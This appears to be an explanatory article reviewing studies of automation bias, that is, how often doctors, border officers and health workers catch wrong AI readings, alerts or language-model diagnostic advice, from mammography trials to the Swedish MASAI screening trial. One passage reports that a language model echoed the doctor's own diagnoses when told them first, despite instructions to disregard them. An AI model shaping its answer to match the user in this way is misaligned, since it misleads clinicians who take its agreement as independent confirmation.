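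An officer who received that result could ask the questions again, but a second truthful answer would look the same as a well-rehearsed lie. Studying the traveller's facial movements would not reveal the error either, because psychologists know of no movement that reliably gives a liar away. People who judge lies by watching and listening do only slightly better than chance. The officer can check a claim about a hotel booking or an employer by telephone, but that tests the claim directly and makes the lie detector unnecessary.

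The project's defenders could point out that it was research, that participants had volunteered and that a human officer would always make the final decision. But the officer's decision offers little protection when the officer has no better evidence than the machine, because the officer can then follow or ignore the score but cannot correct it.

### Rejections that nobody has published

There is little data across immigration control on how often officials reject a recommendation. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which people immigration officials should pursue among those already in the UK, and what action to take. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and publicised them in 2024.

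The Guardian reported from these documents that an official must give a written explanation to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click. Campaigners fear that this encourages officials to approve whatever the tool suggests. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, that it helps staff prioritise their work, and that a person remains responsible for each decision.

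Asking officials for reasons only when they reject the tool's recommendation discourages careless rejections, which matters if the tool is usually right. But disagreeing then takes longer than agreeing, so an uncertain official with a long list of cases will find it easier to accept. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that difference but slow everyone down.

The Home Office does not appear to have published how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations, or how often those rejections turn out to be justified. The written explanations should make at least the rejections easy to count.

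## Do doctors catch wrong AI readings of medical images?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can examine the image herself, and she has years of training in interpreting it. A border officer who receives a risk alert cannot look at the evidence behind it. In experiments, doctors still follow many wrong AI readings despite these advantages. It is hard to establish how many, despite the headline figures, because few of the studies count the same thing.

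### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Several later studies use this experiment for comparison.

The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. These experiments use categories 1 to 5. Categories 1 and 2 mean that the image shows nothing or something harmless, so the woman goes back to routine screening. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another image within months. Categories 4 and 5 mean that cancer is possible or very likely, and they normally lead to a biopsy. The category largely decides what happens next, although it is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) points out. Confusing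 a 1 with a 2 hardly matters to the patient, but confusing a 3 with a 4 can lead to a needless biopsy or leave a cancer untreated for months.

The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Of the suggestions for the remaining 40 mammograms, 12 were wrong.

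| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the table is the difference between the inexperienced readers' accuracy with good advice and with bad advice. It doesn't show how much bad advice alone lowered their accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If, for example, the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40.

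The break-even test can be applied without that baseline. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 later mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have rated about 62% of the 40 correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the five very experienced readers did about as well as they would have by copying every suggestion.

The inexperienced readers were also the most influenced by suggested categories that were too high, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. In a clinic, this kind of error can lead to unnecessary biopsies.

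In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts that the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not that it measures the size of the effect in routine screening. The experiment's AI was wrong in 30% of cases, which is far worse than anything in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate may also have made the radiologists warier than they would be of a reliable product.

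### False marks on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested radiologists with a commercial AI product and real mistakes it had made. The software marks possible cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries that can burst, on a type of MRI scan that shows the blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark from the software, typically on a harmless loop or a widening where a small artery branches off. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the marks before the plain images.

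Each reader rated each stretch of artery from 1, "certainly no aneurysm", to 4, "certainly an aneurysm". Where the software had falsely marked an aneurysm, the three residents (doctors still in training) chose "certainly no aneurysm" in 19 of 30 ratings when they saw no mark, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the mark. For the three board-certified radiologists, the count fell from 18 to 14, which was not a significant change. For the three specialist neuroradiologists, it stayed at 19.

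A move from "certainly not" to "likely not" is still a rejection of the mark, so the ratings alone do not show that the residents believed it. More importantly, they recommended some follow-up examination in 22 of the 30 cases when they saw the mark, compared with 10 when they did not. Two of the nine readers said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a mark even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy about a marked scan and expect the radiologist to justify disagreeing with the mark. A reader can therefore recognize that the software is wrong and still recommend a follow-up because of its mark.

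The residents also gained the most. They found 69% of the true aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Everyone read faster with it, and the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. Kim and colleagues had picked the scans for the software's correct or false marks, not for aneurysms it had missed, so accepting every mark was a good way to find aneurysms in this set.

Whether the extra detections justify the extra follow-up examinations depends on prevalence, which Kim and colleagues put at about 2%. Suppose 1,000 people have the scan, 20 have an aneurysm, and the software marks all 20 along with 98 healthy people (an invented figure). If residents behaved as they did in the experiment, they would find about 6 more aneurysms than they would alone and order about 39 more follow-up examinations. Most of the readers would probably accept that result, since they overwhelmingly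 agreed that missing an aneurysm is worse than a false alarm. But many aneurysms never burst, and readers also worried that false marks could lead to invasive procedures with complications.

### Residents, categories and treatment plans

Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at doctors in training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, with no images. Each description gave the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Every resident saw estimates that fit the case for some cases and estimates that were off by 33 to 80 percentage points for others. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

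Wrong AI estimates barely affected the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Their plans were right in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was correct and 89.3% when it was wrong. For the ten early-stage residents, the share of right plans fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the patient had cancer and the AI's estimate was falsely low, their share fell from 92% to 48%.

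Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees may read the findings correctly and still let the AI sway the plan, but their figures only partly support this. The early-stage residents' category choices fell from 57.3% correct to 38.7%, and their plans did suffer more. But in cancer cases with a wrong AI estimate, they chose the right category only 16% of the time and the right plan 48% of the time, so they often reached the right plan from a wrong category. Even with an estimate that fit the case, they categorised only 44% of cancers correctly, so lack of skill probably explains their errors as much as deference to the AI does.

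Results were milder in a study that used real software and real images. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging each rated 223 breasts. Four weeks later they saw the images again, together with their own first rating and the output of a commercial program. They changed their rating in 216 of 2,230 readings. Judged against the verdict of two expert radiologists, 131 of those changes made the rating better and 80 made it worse.

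The residents' confidence changed more than their accuracy. The share of readings in which they felt confident rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with the experts went from 46.6% to 47.6%. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence and not the category, and for 271 of these they said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. Some of this may come from seeing an image for the second time, since no group repeated the task without the software. The residents improved more at telling category 3 from category 4, the point at which biopsies begin. They first placed 72.0% of the cases that the experts considered suspicious in category 4 or higher, and afterwards 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms.

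### When the software marks nothing

Kim's readers said they worried little about aneurysms the software might have missed, because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned it to miss as few as possible. Cîrlig's residents behaved similarly. When the program reported no findings, they lowered their ratings 67 times and raised them 12 times.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured how much such reassurance can reduce cancer detection. Ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the product had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI and 39% with it, a drop from about ten cancers to five or six.

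The same readers did better with AI on 14 healthy cases that the product had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 21% of them in the first round, without AI, and 39% in the second, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which the product had placed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when working alone, but only two did with AI. The scores beside the product's marks were low, at 10% and 35%, and may have reassured the readers.

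Both results would also appear if the readers had simply become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, because that lowers the share of cancers found and raises the share of healthy women cleared, whatever the software does. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from this reluctance. Sánchez notes that the readers' gaze changed only on the cases where the product was wrong, which counts against a general shift. But the gaze differences were tiny. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second instead of 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. The two published accounts also differ on where fixations were shorter. The abstract by Taib and colleagues links shorter fixations to false alarms, while AuntMinnie's report links them to missed cancers.

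In the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, uses the eye-tracking data to explain the missed cancers and writes that the visual search "contracted". That is plausible, but differences this small can hardly explain a 32-point drop by themselves. Readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

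An earlier eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center found a clearer change in where people look. The study recorded 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, they spent more time on the areas it had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was still higher with AI (87.2%) than without it (81.7%), and reading took about 30 seconds either way, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

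Omission errors matter less overall when the software rarely misses a cancer. In Taib's test it had missed 14 of 40 cancers. If instead 60 of 10,000 women had cancer and the software left 6 of the 60 unmarked, doctors performing at the rates of Taib's readers would find about 4 of those 6 without AI and about 2 with it. To make up for that loss, the marks would have to help them find 2 more of the other 54, an improvement of less than 4 percentage points. So even if AI makes doctors much more likely to miss unmarked cancers in a laboratory test, it could still help them find more cancers overall in practice. Only trials in real screening programmes can show whether it does.

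### Do explanations help?

If doctors follow wrong AI readings because they can't see the reasons for them, showing the reasons should help. In medical imaging, the AI's explanation is usually a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its reading.

The most encouraging result comes from a Milan study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus saliency maps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the readers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. A one-category shift is plausible enough to escape notice. The radiologists followed the altered recommendations in about a third of cases without saliency maps and in about 17% with them.

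In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on diseased and healthy images) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's score. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain came from healthy images, of which the first group must have cleared about 77% and the second about 68%. Explanations helped these doctors dismiss false alarms but didn't help them find more disease. That makes sense for a map that highlights what the software detected, since it can expose a bad reason for an alarm but can't point to a lesion the software missed.

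Other results are weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and AI predictions. They deliberately biased some of the AI models. One, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with explanations lowered it by 9.1, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The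 explanations were maps that highlighted parts of the X-ray. For the biased models, these parts had no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias, but most clinicians evidently did not recognize it.

The type of error may explain some of the disagreement. The Milan radiologists were specialists judging a one-step shift in a scale they use every day, and a map could show them that the region in question looked ordinary. Jabbour's clinicians were generalists who had to work out from a coloured patch that a model had learnt the wrong thing. The readers in Dratsch's experiment also had a heatmap, but they still followed the wrong suggestions. Pesapane, who found the maps helpful in his own study, warns trainees that a map shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong reading more convincing.

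### Who gains from the help?

Wrong AI advice harmed the readings of inexperienced doctors most in the experiments by Dratsch, Kim and Dusunceli Atman, and in Milan. These doctors also have the most to gain from correct advice, as Kim's residents showed. Pesapane mentions a study published in July 2026 in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists.

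Experience is a less reliable guide than this suggests. In the largest comparison of individual readers, *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (2024), Feiyang Yu and colleagues examined how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Years of practice, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker readers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The other studies had only three to eleven people in each experience group, so one or two unusual readers could account for much of the pattern. Hospitals therefore have little evidence for giving AI only to junior doctors or for withholding it from them.

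Doctors can also err by ignoring the AI. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. If a rib shadow leads both the doctor and the AI to report a tumour, their agreement adds little evidence, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will become too confident.

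*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) measured how often doctors reject correct AI advice. In the study, 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments looked for a collapsed lung on 20 chest X-rays, first alone and then with the output of a program that was right every time. On the subtle cases, doctors initially answered "no" 339 times. After the program marked the lung, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of these cases but rejected the correct warning of a life-threatening condition in the other 128 (38%). The true rate is uncertain because the answer options confused people, and about 30% of all response pairs were contradictory.

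When doctors follow bad AI advice, the fact that it came from an AI may matter little. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### How many wrong readings get through

The share of wrong recommendations that doctors follow (1 minus the catch rate) is the natural measure for comparing these studies, but only the Milan study reports it directly. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologists followed 65 of 180 altered recommendations (36.1%) when they saw the AI's answer first. When they gave their own answer first, they switched from a correct answer to the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The similar percentages do not show that the order is irrelevant, because only the first can include cases in which the radiologist would have made the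 same mistake alone.

For other studies, one can calculate how often doctors' final readings were wrong when the AI was wrong, and look at that rate alongside whatever comparison the researchers provided.

| Study and readers | What counts as an error | Error rate when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced | Wrong category | 80.2% | 20.3% with right advice |
| Dratsch, very experienced | Wrong category | 54.5% | 17.7% with right advice |
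| Dusunceli Atman, early-stage residents | Wrong plan | 54.7% | 22.7% with right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman, advanced residents | Wrong plan | 10.7% | 9.3% with right advice |
| Kim, residents | Follow-up of a false mark | 73% | 33% without AI |
| Taib, screening readers | Cancer missed | 61% | 29% without AI |

These rates only approximate how often readers followed wrong recommendations. A radiologist in Dratsch's experiment could reject the suggested category and choose a different wrong one, and Taib's readers missed 29% of the cancers even without software. The table leaves out Cîrlig's study because it did not separate the program's right outputs from its wrong ones, and Cırıl's because it included no wrong outputs.

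A fairer measure is the share of cases a doctor gets right alone but wrong after seeing a wrong AI reading. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues does not report this measure. Kim's and Taib's studies allow a rough estimate because the same people also read the same images without AI. Kim's residents recommended no follow-up for 20 of the 30 falsely marked places when they worked alone, but for only 8 when they saw the marks, a drop of 60%. With wrong AI readings, Taib's readers missed about 45% of the cancers they could find unaided. For the Milan radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's reading, the figure is at least 34%, and it would be 42% if their first answers had been right in 80% of cases.

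## Do doctors catch wrong diagnostic advice from a language model?

When an AI marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can check it by looking at that spot. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give diagnostic advice as a written argument. For example, the advice might be that angina is the most likely diagnosis because the patient has chest pain on exertion and an abnormal heart tracing. To check this, a doctor has to find each fact in the patient's record, look for facts missing from the argument, and decide whether the diagnosis follows. That takes longer than a second look at an image, and the argument can read just as smoothly when one of its facts is wrong.

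*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trial described below. The system's output included a fever, although the patient's temperature in the case description was 99.6°F, below the 100.4°F threshold. A doctor noticed and objected, and the system corrected the error. Doctors can't question an AI's mark on a scan in this way, but a doctor who hadn't gone back to the temperature would have had no reason to object.

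*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI's output more when it is harder to verify. Fluent prose may also increase deference, at least among people without medical training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study from August 2026 in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. A language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors were about as accurate as usual even when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The doctors' result may not apply to diagnoses based on a long written record, because doctors can look at a skin condition themselves.

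### Errors in three cases out of six

The most direct test of whether doctors catch a language model's errors took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written case vignettes, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

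Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

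These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed set was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group's first choice was right in only about 62% of the altered cases, 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The advice can't have misled physicians who didn't open it, so the drop among those who did may have been about 41 points.

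As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no group worked without AI, so some of this drop may come from losing good advice. Everyone had taken the course and had the same 12.5 minutes per case, so the trial can't show whether training helps or what effect hurrying has. It does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice.

The problem persists with a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Physicians who also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. A gain that large would be unlikely if physicians already caught nearly all the errors without the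 cues.

### When the model alone scored higher

An earlier trial pointed to the opposite problem, that doctors may fail to use a model's correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 50 American physicians had an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six difficult vignettes. Physicians who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

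The physicians may not have seen answers as good as those the model gave on its own. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for the model alone, but the physicians wrote their own, and some had never used a chatbot. The scoring also rewarded a well-organised list of evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model produces easily.

Everett and colleagues studied this problem using the same vignettes and scoring. They gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse each case separately from the physician, describe where the two disagreed, and criticise both analyses. Of these physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other 43 answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it. The group that answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The group that saw the AI's analysis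 first scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group's score with its help.

The 3-point difference between seeing the AI's answer first and deciding first could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. But the researchers had not inserted any errors and the model was usually right, so deferring to it generally helped. In the skin study, according to Columbia DBMI, even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

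When a doctor decides first and tells a language model the answer, the model's own answer can shift towards it. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. When the doctor had answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the model had answered first, even though its instructions were to disregard the doctor's answer. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and gets it back has therefore learned less than if a colleague had reached the same diagnosis independently.

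### Should doctors defer more or check more?

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors should simply defer to a language model. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of 302. A physician who overruled the model on cases like these would usually be wrong. But the trial in Pakistan supports checking the model's advice, because physicians there accepted errors that a more careful check might have exposed.

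By the break-even test, which view is right depends on how accurate the model is. On the assumption above, the physicians in Pakistan had a catch rate of about 62%. When the advice was sound, their first choice was still wrong in 9.5% of cases, which serves as a rough wrongful override rate. The ratio of the two rates is about 6.5, so physicians like these would improve on a model that is right less than about 87% of the time and do worse than a more accurate one.

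| Model's diagnosis right | Ratio required | Diagnosis right after the physicians' check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 76% |
| 80% | 4 | 85% |
| 95% | 19 | 89% |

These rates come from 44 people, and physicians might catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rare. Still, the table shows why the two views seem to conflict. Checking helps a great deal when half of the advice is wrong, as it was in the Pakistani trial, but does harm when 95% of it is right. However, if missing a dangerous illness is ten times as bad as ordering a needless test, the ratio needed to justify questioning reassuring advice that is 95% accurate is only 1.9, which these physicians would easily exceed.

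Doctors catch fewer of a language model's errors when the errors are persuasive, which makes their checking less valuable. This is a good reason to use the model less or to find a better way of checking. Asking doctors to do more of the same checking will achieve little if they can't tell a persuasive error from a sound argument.

### From written cases to real patients

A vignette makes a language model look better at diagnosis than it would be in a clinic, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. In a clinic, the model has only the information the clinician thought to ask for and record, and the clinician also has to check the advice while looking after the patient.

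*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test of an AI assistant with 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The cases were deliberately hard. The assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor could see them in only 140. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when they could see the suggestions and 65% when they could not. Consultations took about six minutes with the assistant, about 35 seconds longer than without it.

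When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 19 of 47 where the doctor couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant independently, so the 29 matches are not by themselves evidence of heavy over-reliance.

None of these trials took place in an emergency department or compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a Chinese language model as an aid for interns diagnosing 200 critically ill patients. The study was retrospective, so it can't show how doctors would respond to the advice during an emergency.

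#### Health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21 health workers who saw patients at two Nigerian clinics over 660 visits. The workers had three-year diplomas and were not doctors. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

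The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Following more or fewer of them would therefore have added or removed good and bad changes in roughly equal numbers. The workers needed a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had noted, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physician's.

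The workers overwhelmingly found the advice helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, which suggests that a plan can look more convincing on paper without being better for the patient.

#### Clinical officers in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used such a system in 2024. The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians therefore kept out about 42% of the harmful advice, although some of the 67 may match what the clinician had already planned. In 118 encounters, which may overlap with the 115, the final notes removed a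 risk that was in the clinician's first version.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that followed in 2025. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of the officers used AI Consult, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) calls a safety net because it looks for possible errors in clinicians' notes and decisions. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Statistical adjustment reversed the direction of this difference, but it remained compatible with chance. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, about as long as the American physicians spent on a vignette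 that already contained the patient's history and test results.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which warn of a serious problem in the officer's notes. The panel rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. With 918 good alerts to 42 bad ones, the officers would have had to reject bad alerts at about 22 times the rate of good ones for rejections to do more good than harm. They rejected 232 alerts outright. Even if these included all 82 bad and neutral alerts, the other 150 were good, which is 16% of all the good alerts. The officers therefore rejected bad alerts at no more than about 6 times the rate of good ones, and by the panel's ratings they should have deferred more.

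The panel, however, worked from written records. In Nigeria, reviewers who read written notes viewed a language model's advice more favourably than physicians who had examined the patients. Some of the Kenyan officers may have rejected an alert because of something they saw or heard but did not write down.

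## What has AI assistance done in clinical use?

In the largest trials, screening programmes that adopted AI found more cancers. This suggests that the help AI gives outweighed mistakes like those in laboratory tests, where doctors followed many wrong AI readings and missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. The strongest evidence comes from Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening. Most other studies compare groups that may have differed in other ways, or the months before and after a hospital introduced AI.

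### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, and either could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

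*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to the other half. A commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but these stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished reading and switched them on. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% separately. Radiologists made all the recall decisions, but they had instructions to recall the women in this group for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

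| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. The last row of the table, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These are a better test of safety than the number of cancers found, because many cancers missed at screening are later diagnosed as interval cancers.

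The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but does not establish a decrease. Lund University nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening rather than between screenings (interval cancers), rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the rise came from finding 76 more cancers at screening; there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early may help. Others might never have harmed the woman, but finding them also raises sensitivity.

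It is also unclear whether other countries would see the same gain. MASAI used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were experienced. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found almost the same cancer detection rate with AI as with ordinary double reading (a ratio of 1.01). It describes MASAI as the only clear outlier among studies in which AI sorted the mammograms. A programme that copied the Swedish arrangement would be more likely to reduce the number of readings than to find 29% more cancers.

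### Did the radiologists catch the software's errors?

MASAI tested a whole arrangement, including the scores, the marks and the change to single reading, so its good results do not show that radiologists caught the program's mistakes. The AI group had about 420 cancers, including those that appeared between screenings. Suppose the program flagged 378 of them and missed 42. Radiologists would find 338 cancers if they found 85% of those it flagged and 40% of those it missed, but also if they found 89% of those it flagged and none of those it missed.

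The trial has better evidence on false alarms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that the program flagged 490 of the first 80,000 women as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. They dismissed the other 301 despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If none of the 301 had cancer, the radiologists rejected 85% of the false alarms in this group, so they were not approving whatever the program flagged.

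Some of those dismissals may have been mistakes. In earlier studies with the same program, 45% of women with interval cancers had received the highest score, 10, at their last screening. If that share held in MASAI, about 37 of the 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group had a score of 10 when radiologists cleared them.

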